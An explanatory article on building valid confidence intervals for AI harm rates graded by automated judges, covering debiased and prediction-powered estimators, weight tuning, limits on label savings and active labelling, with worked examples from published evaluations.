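# Confidence intervals for AI safety estimates from learned judges: what can be validated without assumptions about the judge's errors

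## The estimation problem and what a confidence interval promises

Evaluators of AI language models measure how often a model behaves harmfully by sending it a large set of prompts and grading the replies. Human grading is slow and expensive, so an automated judge, usually another language model or a classifier trained for the purpose, grades most of them. Because the judge makes mistakes, evaluators often have humans grade a small sample too, use it to estimate the judge's average error, and correct the judge's figure by that amount. They then publish the corrected percentage with a confidence interval, such as 5% plus or minus 1 percentage point.

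The "plus or minus 1" can be trustworthy even when nobody knows how the judge errs, provided the evaluators ensure this in advance by how they choose responses for human labelling. The safe way is to draw the responses at random with known probabilities. Evaluators cannot, in general, confirm the interval afterwards by testing the data. If nobody knows how the responses were chosen for labelling, a test can sometimes show that the interval is wrong, but it cannot show that the interval is valid without assumptions about the judge's errors.

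### Bias, standard error and coverage

The *human label* of a response is 1 if a human applying a stated rule calls it harmful, and 0 otherwise. The *harm rate*, θ, is the share of responses in a defined population that humans would label 1. The judge predicts each response's human label, either as a yes or no or as a probability. An estimator is any procedure that computes a single estimate of θ from the available predictions and labels.

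Two properties of an estimator matter here, both defined by imagining the whole exercise repeated with fresh samples. *Bias* is the average of the estimates minus θ. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the estimates, so it measures how much they scatter around their own average, which may differ from θ. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, usually in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but the bias may not shrink at all.

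The usual interval is the *Wald interval*:

estimate ± 1.96 × estimated standard error

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The estimated standard error of a simple proportion p among n independent responses is √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Coverage* is how often the interval contains θ over repeated sampling. A 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95%. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single published interval, which either contains θ or does not. The procedure achieves this coverage only if the estimates are roughly normal, the estimated standard error is about right, and the estimates centre on θ.

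Suppose the true harm rate is 5%, the standard error is 1 percentage point, and the judge's errors have shifted the estimates so that they centre on 6%. The bias then equals one standard error. The 95% interval contains the true rate only when the estimate lands between 3.04% and 6.96%, which happens about 83% of the time if the estimates are normally distributed. The interval therefore misses the truth about 17% of the time instead of 5%, and its width does not reveal the bias.

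Coverage in this calculation depends only on the ratio of bias to standard error. Coverage is still 92% when the bias is half a standard error, which many people would tolerate, but it falls to 48% when the bias is two standard errors. This is a problem for large automated evaluations because, if the bias stays fixed, more data make the interval narrower and less likely to contain the true value. With a bias of 1 point, for example, quadrupling the sample halves the standard error and lowers coverage from 83% to 48%.

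### Which prompts, and harmful by whose rule

A confidence interval estimates a single quantity, here the rate of harmful verdicts under a stated labelling rule for a stated population of prompts. A valid interval for that rate gives no information about the rate for other prompts or under a stricter or looser rule.

The choice of population changes the width of the interval as well as its meaning. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. The same distinction applies to harm rates.

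If a model always replies harmfully to 5 of 100 prompts and never to the other 95, its harm rate on that fixed set is 5%. The standard error is zero because every rerun gives the same rate. But if the 100 prompts were drawn at random from a very large pool, and the goal is to estimate the harm rate for the whole pool, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, because another draw could include more or fewer prompts that elicit harmful replies.

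NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, includes a comparison of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions, are wider than those for accuracy on the fixed benchmark because they account for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. The textbook formula (standard deviation over the square root of the number of questions) gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed set. Keller and colleagues also offer a regression approach, the generalized linear mixed model, which narrows the intervals for the wider population but requires extra assumptions about the data.

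The wider reading requires the prompts to represent the larger pool in a way that one can describe, ideally as a random draw. Safety evaluations often fail to meet this condition. A compiled list of harmful requests is not a random draw from what users send. For such a list, the appropriate target is usually the list itself, or a population that the evaluator can sample from, such as last month's logged conversations.

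### A data set with a human label on every response

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides an example small enough to follow by hand. The study used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely reused test set, to attack two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack, GCG, appends an optimised string of text to each request. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 harmful (4.6%), 22 from Llama-2 and 26 from Llama-3.

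A harm rate depends heavily on how the labelling rule defines harm. For high-severity requests, such as weapons or malware, a response counts as harmful if the model agrees and offers steps toward the goal, even if the steps would not fully work. For lower-severity requests, such as fake news or insults, a response counts only if its content could plausibly cause harm, which excludes obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction. Refusals, off-topic answers and responses that only discuss the request never count. For example, one model agreed to a bomb-making request but then gave a sauce recipe, which the rule counts as a failed attack. The first author wrote the rule after a pilot on 520 other responses, made no further changes to it, and then labelled the responses without seeing any evaluator's verdict.

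Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same responses. One is a plain text search, which counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of 37 refusal phrases. Three are classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, and OpenAI's Moderation service. The other four are prompts for the language model GPT-4o that differ in whether they ask for a score or a yes-or-no verdict and whether they state criteria for harm. In the table, a miss is a response that the annotator labelled harmful and the evaluator passed, and a false alarm is the reverse. The last column is calculated from the counts.

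| Evaluator | Misses | False alarms | Rate, Llama-2 | Rate, Llama-3 | Rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Refusal-phrase search | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
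| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 4.4% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, score, criteria | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The evaluators' rates for a single model range from 1.9% to 7.7% for the same text. A judge's error in the overall rate is its false alarms minus its misses, divided by the number of responses, and this has little to do with how often the judge is right. Llama Guard 3 misclassifies 23 responses and overstates the rate by 1.6 points. OpenAI Moderation misclassifies 80 but overstates the rate by only 1.0 point, because its misses and false alarms largely cancel. The GPT-4o prompt that asks for a score without criteria misses a third of the harmful responses but matches the human rate exactly. So a judge's agreement with humans on individual responses is not evidence of how large its bias in the rate is.

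Suppose an evaluator had no human labels and put a Wald interval around the judge's own rate, treating the 1,040 responses as independent draws. The interval would run from 4.8% to 7.7% with Llama Guard 3 and from 2.1% to 4.2% with the HarmBench classifier. These intervals do not overlap, and neither contains the human figure of 4.6%. OpenAI Moderation, the least accurate of the eight judges, gives an interval from 4.2% to 7.0%, which does contain the human figure. If Llama Guard 3's bias in the wider population were 1.6 points, as it is in this sample, that would be about 2.2 standard errors, and the nominal 95% interval would cover the true rate about 41% of the time. With four times as many responses, coverage would drop below 1%.

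A judge's bias also depends on what it is grading. The HarmBench classifier flagged 23 Llama-2 responses as harmful, close to the annotator's 22, but only 10 Llama-3 responses, compared with the annotator's 26. Most of the harmful Llama-3 responses it missed were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. Applying a correction measured on Llama-2 would have barely changed the Llama-3 count. OpenAI Moderation errs in the opposite direction on Llama-3, with 34 false alarms. The phrase search identifies 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation's verdicts make Llama-3 look significantly more vulnerable than Llama-2, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the human labels show no significant difference.

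Some of these "errors" are disagreements about what counts as harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses are replies to misinformation requests. The reason for a disagreement does not matter for estimation. Once the evaluator has chosen the human verdict under a stated rule as the reference, any departure from it is an error, and the evaluator needs to estimate the average error. The debiased estimator takes the mean of the human label minus the judge's prediction in a labelled sample and adds it to the judge's average.

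The human verdicts used as the reference can be wrong. One person labeled this data set, and Wan and colleagues treat the labels as "one explicit reference rather than as ground truth". They note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country. If a second annotator had found a net ten more harmful responses, the harm rate would have risen by about one percentage point, as much as OpenAI Moderation's net error. An interval built on the first annotator's labels does not include that uncertainty, because it is meant to cover only the harm rate under that annotator's verdicts.

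### A published safety rate from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives a "harmless response rate" for single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate is 94.67% (± 0.73%) for the model without a system prompt, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the consumer service claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Where it reports these figures, Anthropic does not name the grader, say whether the margin is a standard error or a 95% interval, or give a human-labelled sample used to measure the grader's error. Its policy experts did read transcripts to describe the model's behaviour qualitatively.

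Anthropic calls its grading of this test deliberately conservative, and adds that many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. If humans applying Anthropic's rule would also call those responses harmful, the rule is broad and the harm rate is an unbiased estimate under that rule. If they would not, the grader overstates the harm rate by design, and the ± 0.73% does not account for the overstatement. Having humans label a few hundred randomly chosen responses would help a lot in determining which is true.

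The card for the earlier Claude Opus 5 explicitly mentions an automated grader in one place, a test of political even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of prompts. Anthropic had "a Claude grader" score the responses and reported that on claude.ai the model acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of cases, compared with 59.5% for its predecessor. The text reports no interval for either percentage and no human-labelled sample.

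Both cards also report the harmless response rate for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai. The Opus 5 card reports 98.51% (± 0.14%), and the later card reports 99.54% (± 0.07%). The difference is more than seven times the larger margin. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its evaluations, so the two figures could both be correct for their own versions of the test.

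## The debiased estimator and its interval, step by step

Write Y for the human label of a response and f for the judge's prediction. The difference Y − f is the *residual*. With N responses that no human has labelled and a smaller number n that humans have, the debiased estimator is the sum of two averages:

estimate = (average of f over the N unlabelled responses) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled responses)

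Suppose a judge classifies each response as harmful or harmless. The residual is 1 when the judge misses a harmful response, −1 when it raises a false alarm, and 0 when it agrees with the human. The judge flags 6% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. Humans label another 200, drawn at random from the same source, and find 9 harmful. The judge flags 8 of those 9 and 4 of the harmless responses. The residuals sum to 1 − 4 = −3, so their average is −3/200, or −1.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 6% to 4.5%.

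An evaluator could also ignore the judge and report 9 out of 200, which happens to be 4.5% as well. Both estimators are unbiased if the labelled responses are a random draw, so the only reason to use the judge is to get a more precise estimate. The correction is meant to solve a problem described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The small labelled set alone gives a noisy estimate, and the judge alone gives a biased one.

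### The variance and the interval

The labelled and unlabelled responses are separate random samples, so the errors in the two averages are independent and their variances add:

variance of the estimate = σ_f²/N + σ_r²/n

Here σ_f² is the variance of the judge's predictions from one response to another, and σ_r² is the variance of the residual. The 95% Wald interval follows by taking the square root, with both variances estimated from the data:

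estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ_f²/N + σ_r²/n)

In the example, the judge's verdicts have variance 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Five of the 200 residuals are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, so the average squared residual is 5/200 = 0.025. Subtracting the square of the mean residual (0.015² = 0.0002) leaves a variance of 0.0248. Dividing each variance by its sample size gives 0.0564/10,000 = 0.0000056 and 0.0248/200 = 0.000124. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 1.14 percentage points, and the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.7%. With the human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.045 × 0.955/200), or 1.47 points, and the interval runs from 1.6% to 7.4%.

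The judge's term contributes only about 4% of the variance. Having the judge grade another million responses would lower the standard error from 1.14 to 1.11 points, while 200 more human labels with the same mix of residuals would lower it to 0.82. Once N is much larger than n, the number of human labels is the main limit on precision, and the judge improves precision only to the extent that residuals vary less than labels do.

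The comparison that matters is therefore between σ_r² and σ_Y², the variance of the human label. For a yes-or-no judge both have simple forms. If m is the share of responses that the judge misses and a is the share on which it raises a false alarm, then

σ_r² = (m + a) − (m − a)²  and  σ_Y² = θ(1 − θ)

When harms are rare and the judge is fairly accurate, the squared terms are tiny, so the residual variance is roughly the judge's error rate and the label variance is roughly the harm rate. As a rule of thumb, when N is large, the judge narrows the interval if its error rate is lower than the harm rate.

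The judge's bias hardly affects the residual variance. The correction removes the average error and leaves the scatter of the errors around that average. If a judge gave every response a probability two percentage points too high, its uncorrected average would be off by two points, but its residual variance would not change.

### Two hundred labels from a population of 1,040

Wan and colleagues have a human label for each of their 1,040 responses to the GCG attack, 48 of which are harmful. We can therefore treat these responses as the whole population and calculate the expected standard error exactly for each judge when an evaluator runs the judge on all 1,040 and draws 200 at random for human labelling.

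This changes the variance formula in two ways. The judge's average over the whole population is now an exact number with no sampling error, so the σ_f²/N term disappears. The remaining term shrinks because the sample is a sizeable part of the population: a response that already has a label contributes no uncertainty, and if the evaluator labelled all 1,040 there would be no error left. The *finite-population factor* accounts for this. It equals (1,040 − 200)/(1,040 − 1) = 840/1,039 = 0.808, so

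standard error = √(0.808 × variance/200)

The variance is the label's variance when only human labels are used, 0.0462 × 0.9538 = 0.0440, and the residual's variance for the debiased estimator. Llama Guard 3 misses 3 harmful responses and raises 20 false alarms, so its residual variance is 23/1,040 − (17/1,040)² = 0.0221 − 0.0003 = 0.0218. OpenAI Moderation misses 35 and raises 45 false alarms, which gives 80/1,040 − (10/1,040)² = 0.0769 − 0.0001 = 0.0768. The table also includes the GPT-4o prompt that asks for a score without criteria, which makes 16 errors of each kind.

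| Estimator | Judge's bias before correction | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | 0.0440 | 1.33 points |
| Debiased, Llama Guard 3 | +1.6 points | 0.0218 | 0.94 points |
| Debiased, GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 0 | 0.0308 | 1.12 points |
| Debiased, OpenAI Moderation | +1.0 point | 0.0768 | 1.76 points |

Llama Guard 3 halves the variance, so a 95% interval built with it extends about 1.8 points either side of the estimate, compared with 2.6 points for the human labels alone. Used this way, OpenAI Moderation widens the interval to 3.5 points either side, because it makes 80 errors and there are only 48 harmful responses.

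The GPT-4o prompt has no bias on these data, but it gives a wider interval than Llama Guard 3, which overstates the harm rate by a third. An evaluator with no human labels would do better with an unbiased judge, but one with a random labelled sample should prefer the judge that makes fewer mistakes, even if most of them are in the same direction.

### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians have long used this estimator, which they call the *difference estimator*, when they have a cheap measurement for everyone and an expensive one for only a sample. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it to medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients, and any other quantity that minimises an average convex loss. Their title gave this family of methods its current name, and they call the average prediction error the "rectifier".

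Their central claim is that the intervals are valid "without making any assumptions on the machine-learning algorithm" that supplies the predictions. For a mean, they prove that coverage reaches at least the stated level as both samples grow, and they also give wider intervals with guarantees at finite sample sizes. The predictor can be arbitrarily bad. The sampling cannot: in the basic version, the labelled and unlabelled items must be independent draws from one common distribution, and the predictor must not have learned from either set. (Extensions in the same work relax the first condition for certain known kinds of shift between the two sets.)

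In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms. Volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo 2 project had labelled a large collection of telescope images. In each of 100 trials, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a small random subset of those labels and a computer-vision model's predictions for the remaining images. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels with the predictions and 449 without. An interval that treated the predictions as labels missed the true fraction. Across the six applications for which they report such counts, the predictions reduced the number of labels needed by between 15%, for a study of gene expression, and 60%, for one on protein structure.

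Several groups have since applied the method to AI evaluation with language models as judges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists many such studies and notes that most assume a fixed sampling scheme, in which earlier human verdicts do not affect which items humans see next.

### Power tuning: how much weight to give the judge

The OpenAI Moderation case exposes a defect in the basic estimator, which trusts the judge fully however poor it is. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

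estimate = (average of Y over the labelled) + λ × (average of f over the unlabelled − average of f over the labelled)

At λ = 0 the estimate is the human average and doesn't use the judge. At λ = 1 it equals the debiased estimator given above. The bracketed term is the difference between the judge's averages on two random samples from the same population, so it averages zero over repeated sampling, and the estimator is unbiased for any weight λ fixed in advance.

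The bracket is useful because it reveals an unlucky draw. If the judge flags 4% of the labelled responses and 6% of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains too few harmful responses, and the estimate should go up. How far depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. Written out, the variance is

σ_Y²/n − 2λ × Cov(Y, f)/n + λ² × σ_f² × (1/n + 1/N)

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance of label and prediction. This is a quadratic in λ, and its minimum is at

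λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × σ_f²]

The ratio Cov(Y, f)/σ_f² is the slope from a regression of the human label on the judge's prediction. For a yes-or-no judge, it equals the share of harmful responses among those the judge flags minus the share among those it passes. Llama Guard 3 flags 65 of the 1,040 responses, of which 45 are harmful, and passes 975, of which 3 are harmful, so its slope is 45/65 − 3/975 = 0.69. For OpenAI Moderation, the slope is 13/58 − 35/982 = 0.19. The factor 1 + n/N lowers the weight slightly when the unlabelled set is small, because the judge's average is then noisy too. If the responses a judge flagged were harmful less often than those it passed, its weight would be negative, and the method would still work.

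Putting λ* back into the variance gives

smallest variance = (σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between label and prediction. The bracket can never exceed 1. With the best weight, then, the estimator is never less precise than human labels alone, and a useless judge with ρ = 0 simply gets weight zero.

In the population of 1,040, the judge's average also includes the labelled responses, which removes the factor 1 + n/N from both formulas. The table below gives the best weights and the resulting standard errors for 200 labels. Its last column is the variance with human labels alone divided by the tuned variance.

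| Judge | Best weight | Standard error, weight 1 | Standard error, best weight | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 2.9 times |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 0.65 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.19 | 1.76 | 1.31 | 1.04 times |

OpenAI Moderation makes the estimator worse at weight 1, but with tuning it helps very slightly, giving 1.31 points compared with 1.33 for human labels alone. Tuning also helps with good judges. Llama Guard 3 raises enough false alarms that discounting its verdicts by about 30% works better than giving them weight 1. If the slope is below one half, using a judge at weight 1 makes this estimator worse than using no judge.

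These figures use the best weight for the whole population, which a real evaluator does not know. PPI++ estimates this weight, taking the covariance from the labelled responses and the variance of the predictions from all responses. It is therefore guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only asymptotically, as the number of labels grows and the estimated weight converges. With few labels, error in the estimated weight can make it do worse.

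Simulations in the PPI++ paper show this pattern for judges of varying accuracy. The true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the predictions add noise with standard deviation 0.1, 1 or 2, and there are 10,000 unlabelled points. At the lowest noise level, the tuned and untuned estimators perform alike. At the highest, the residual variance is 4, so the formulas above give an untuned interval about twice as wide as the one from labels alone. They also give a best weight of about 0.2, which makes the tuned interval about 10% narrower than the one from labels alone. Over 100 trials per setting, the tuned estimator was essentially never worse than the untuned estimator or labels alone.

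In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested both versions by estimating the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from a small number of true labels. The "judge" was each classifier's own confidence that its answer was right. Across 250 random splits of the data, adding the judge's scores improved precision about as much as having 50% more labels would have. By the variance formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. Tuning made little difference to the error of the estimates, presumably because the confidence scores were already reliable.

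### A ceiling on the labels saved

A gain of 50% is useful, but it is far from letting the judge replace most human labelling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that under a simple condition no better method will close the gap. They consider yes-or-no verdicts and every unbiased estimator that uses n responses with both a human label and a judge's verdict, plus any number with the judge's verdict only. None has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The most that a judge can do is therefore to multiply the value of each human label by

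1/(1 − ρ²)

and grading more responses automatically cannot raise this limit.

They then show that ρ² is at most one half, and the multiplier at most 2, whenever

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with humans ≤ evaluated model's score

In a safety evaluation, the score is the share of responses that humans call safe. The condition therefore means that the judge is right at least half the time but makes at least as many errors as there are harmful responses. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

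A short calculation shows where the one half comes from. The judge's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, and the harmful responses are its misses plus its correct flags. If the errors are at least as numerous as the harmful responses, the false alarms must be at least as numerous as the correct flags, so at most half of what the judge flags is harmful. Let P be that share, R the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, h the harm rate and g the share of all responses that it flags. The squared correlation is exactly

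ρ² = [(R − g)/(1 − g)] × [(P − h)/(1 − h)]

For a judge that does better than chance, the first factor is at most 1 and the second is at most P, which is at most one half. The requirement of at least 50% agreement excludes judges that are informative because they are reliably wrong. By the same reasoning, the regression slope cannot exceed one half, so plain PPI, which gives the judge full weight, brings no gain under this condition, and any saving comes from tuning the weight.

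Of the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared, the ceiling applies only to OpenAI Moderation, which makes 80 errors against 48 harmful responses. The other seven make between 17 and 34 errors, so their savings can exceed a factor of 2, but only four exceed it, and the best reaches 2.9.

High agreement with humans doesn't guarantee that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed, either. Dorner and colleagues give the example of a judge that flags responses at random, at the true harm rate. It has no bias, but it also has no correlation with the human labels, so it saves none of them. With a harm rate of 4.6%, such a judge would agree with the human on 91.2% of responses, compared with 92.3% for OpenAI Moderation.

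A much stronger judge can also add little to the human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred in about 55,000 comparisons. It agreed with the human choice 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. At that correlation, unlimited verdicts from GPT-5.2 improve the estimate as much as collecting about 3% more human labels. Evaluators deciding whether to use a judge should therefore calculate the correlation from their labelled sample rather than rely on a published agreement rate.

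Dorner and colleagues considered new models that outperform their judges on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the strong models of 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judges. The multiplier exceeded 2 only when these judges evaluated a far weaker model, Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, a chatbot comparison with GPT-4 as judge, the multiplier stayed below 2 for all six models.

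The ceiling assumes uniform random labelling and estimators that ignore the content of the prompt, so an evaluator may do somewhat better by sampling some kinds of prompt more heavily or correcting the judge separately for each kind. A judge that reports probabilities also gives more information than one that answers yes or no. In the MMLU experiments, switching Llama-3.1-405B from answers to probabilities raised the multiplier for every model, and pushed it slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which is 5% less accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar ceiling for such judges, but only with the PPI++ estimator, and the condition applies to the judge's probabilities after recalibration.

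They also give a version for better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the evaluated model, with ε at most 1, the multiplier is at most 2/ε. In safety terms, ε is the judge's error rate divided by the harm rate, so large savings are hard to achieve for the safest models. For example, if human labelers would rate 99.53% of responses harmless, which is Anthropic's figure for claude.ai, a judge could save more than half the labels only if it erred on fewer than one response in 200. To save 90% of them, a multiplier of 10, it could err on no more than about one in 1,000.

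## Random labelling removes the judge's errors from the bias

If the evaluator fixes the judge's predictions before randomly choosing which responses humans label, the judge's errors do not bias the debiased estimate, however inaccurate the judge is.

### The proof for equal probabilities

The population here is a fixed set of N responses, including the ones that humans will label. Response i has a prediction f_i, which the judge has already made, and a human label Y_i, the verdict a human would give if they reviewed it. Both are fixed numbers. Only the choice of which n responses humans review is random, and each response has the same chance, n/N, of being chosen.

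The debiased estimate is the average of f over all N responses plus the average residual over the n labelled ones. The first part is a constant. The second is the mean of a simple random sample, which over repeated draws averages out to the mean of the whole population. So

expected estimate = average of f + average of (Y − f) = average of Y = θ

When the responses to label are chosen at random, the judge's predictions cancel in the expected value of the debiased estimate, even if an adversary who knew every human label chose those predictions. Suppose the adversary made the judge wrong on all 1,040 responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, so that it flagged every harmless response and passed every harmful one. The judge's own rate would be 95.4%, the average residual would be −90.8 points, and the debiased estimate would still centre on 4.6%. However, the estimate would be less precise.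 With 200 labels, its standard error would be 2.7 points, twice that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

The adversary must not know which responses humans will label. Otherwise, it could make the judge agree with the humans on those responses and be wrong on all the others. The residuals would then all be zero, and the estimate would equal the judge's figure. Something similar can happen by accident when developers train a judge on the same labels they later use to correct it.

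If the responses are independent draws from a wider population, the proof is even shorter. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the expected estimate as E[Y] + E[F] − E[F], where F is the judge's prediction. The last two terms cancel for any judge.

Estimating the standard error requires no assumption about the judge either, but with few labels or rare harms, the estimates may not be close enough to normally distributed for the interval to be valid.

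### Unequal labelling probabilities

The evaluator need not give every response the same chance. Let π_i be the labelling probability of response i, and let L_i be 1 if a human labels it and 0 if not. The general estimator is

estimate = average over all N responses of [ f_i + L_i × (Y_i − f_i)/π_i ]

Over repeated draws, L_i averages π_i, which cancels the π_i in the denominator. Each bracket therefore has expected value f_i + (Y_i − f_i) = Y_i, so their average has expected value θ. When every π_i equals n/N, this estimator is the same as the one in the previous proof.

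Dividing by π_i makes up for the responses that were not selected for labelling, so a labelled response with a probability of 0.1 counts ten times. The cancellation requires every π_i to be known and above zero. GLIDE's *Estimators*, the documentation of a software library for these methods, also states this requirement. The draws need not be independent, so an evaluator may select whole conversations at a time. The standard error then also depends on the probability that two responses enter the sample together.

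For example, suppose humans label all 65 responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged and a random 135 of the 975 that it passed, and that 3 of those 975 are misses. The labelling probability is 1 for flagged responses and 135/975 = 0.138 for passed ones, so each miss the humans find counts 7.2 times. The estimate depends only on how many of the 3 misses are among the 135.

| Misses found | Probability | Estimate |
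|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.9% | 4.33% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 5.02% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.72% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 6.41% |

None of the four estimates equals the true rate, but their probability-weighted average is exactly that rate, 4.62%, so the estimator is unbiased. Their standard deviation is 0.42 points, compared with 0.94 when the same 200 labels were spread evenly, or 0.81 with the best weight on the judge. However, misses are so rare that the humans find none in 64% of draws. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the Wald interval shrinks to a single wrong number.

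### Survey sampling and missing data

Survey statisticians derived this estimator by writing a population total as the sum of the predictions plus the sum of the prediction errors. *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (2011) explains that the first sum is known and that they estimate the second from the sample, using design weights. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the difference estimator to 1976 work by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman and shows that PPI++ also has a survey counterpart, the generalized regression estimator.

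Survey statisticians call such methods "model-assisted". The model's predictions can improve precision, but validity depends on the sampling design. Nobody therefore has to show that the judge is accurate, calibrated or equally good on all topics, and an outsider can check the evaluator's procedure without access to the judge's internals.

Statisticians working on missing data derived the same formula, which they call *augmented inverse-probability weighting*. In their problems, some outcomes are missing for reasons the researcher doesn't control, such as patients dropping out of a study. The researcher models both the outcome and the probability of observing it, and the estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it remains valid if either model is correct. Zrnic and Candès (2024) point out in *Active Statistical Inference* that their estimator, the general form above, is essentially this one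 with probabilities that the researcher sets.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) builds a study design on that difference. Human labels are missing only because the evaluator did not ask for them, so the evaluator knows each item's probability of being labelled, and one of the two models is correct by construction. Kim contrasts this with a common practice in which experts rate a convenience sample, the evaluator finds that the judge agrees with them acceptably well, and the judge then replaces them.

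Kim's formula also gives the number of labels to plan for. Suppose the evaluator wants the precision of n* human labels used alone, and the squared correlation between judge and human is ρ². With N responses graded by the judge, solving the formula for the number of human labels gives

n = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/n* − ρ²)

For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the evaluator needs 65 labels if the judge grades 2,000 responses. The evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates it, the evaluator collects too few labels and gets a wider interval than planned, but the estimate is still unbiased.

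### Active labelling

Since any known, positive probabilities will do, an evaluator can choose them to make the interval narrower. *Active labelling* sends responses to humans more often where the judge is more likely to be wrong. If the evaluator decides on each response independently, the variance of the estimate for a fixed population is

variance = (1/N²) × sum over all N responses of (Y_i − f_i)² × (1/π_i − 1)

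A response that the judge gets right adds nothing, whatever its labelling probability π_i. A response that a yes-or-no judge gets wrong adds 1/π_i − 1, which is 4 if π_i is 0.2 and 99 if π_i is 0.01. Zrnic and Candès show that the best labelling probabilities are proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For a yes-or-no judge, this is the square root of the chance of error, so responses with a 16% chance of error should go to humans four times as often as those with a 1% chance.

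Nobody knows these chances exactly, so evaluators use a substitute such as the judge's reported confidence. Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, with a model that predicted each respondent's answer from background information. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging, active labelling needed over 85% fewer answers than a random sample without predictions, and about 25% fewer than random labelling with predictions, so most of the reduction came from the predictions. In an analysis of age and income in census data, choosing whom to label mattered more, reducing the labels needed by over 60% compared with random labelling with predictions. In both cases, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

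A judge that is confident and wrong is dangerous because its mistakes get tiny labelling probabilities, and the estimate jumps when a human does catch one. In a population of 1,040, finding a single harmful case that the judge missed, with a labelling probability of 0.01, raises the estimated harm rate by 9.6 percentage points. The estimate is still correct on average over all samples, but most samples contain no such miss and give an estimate that is slightly too low, while a few give one that is far too high.

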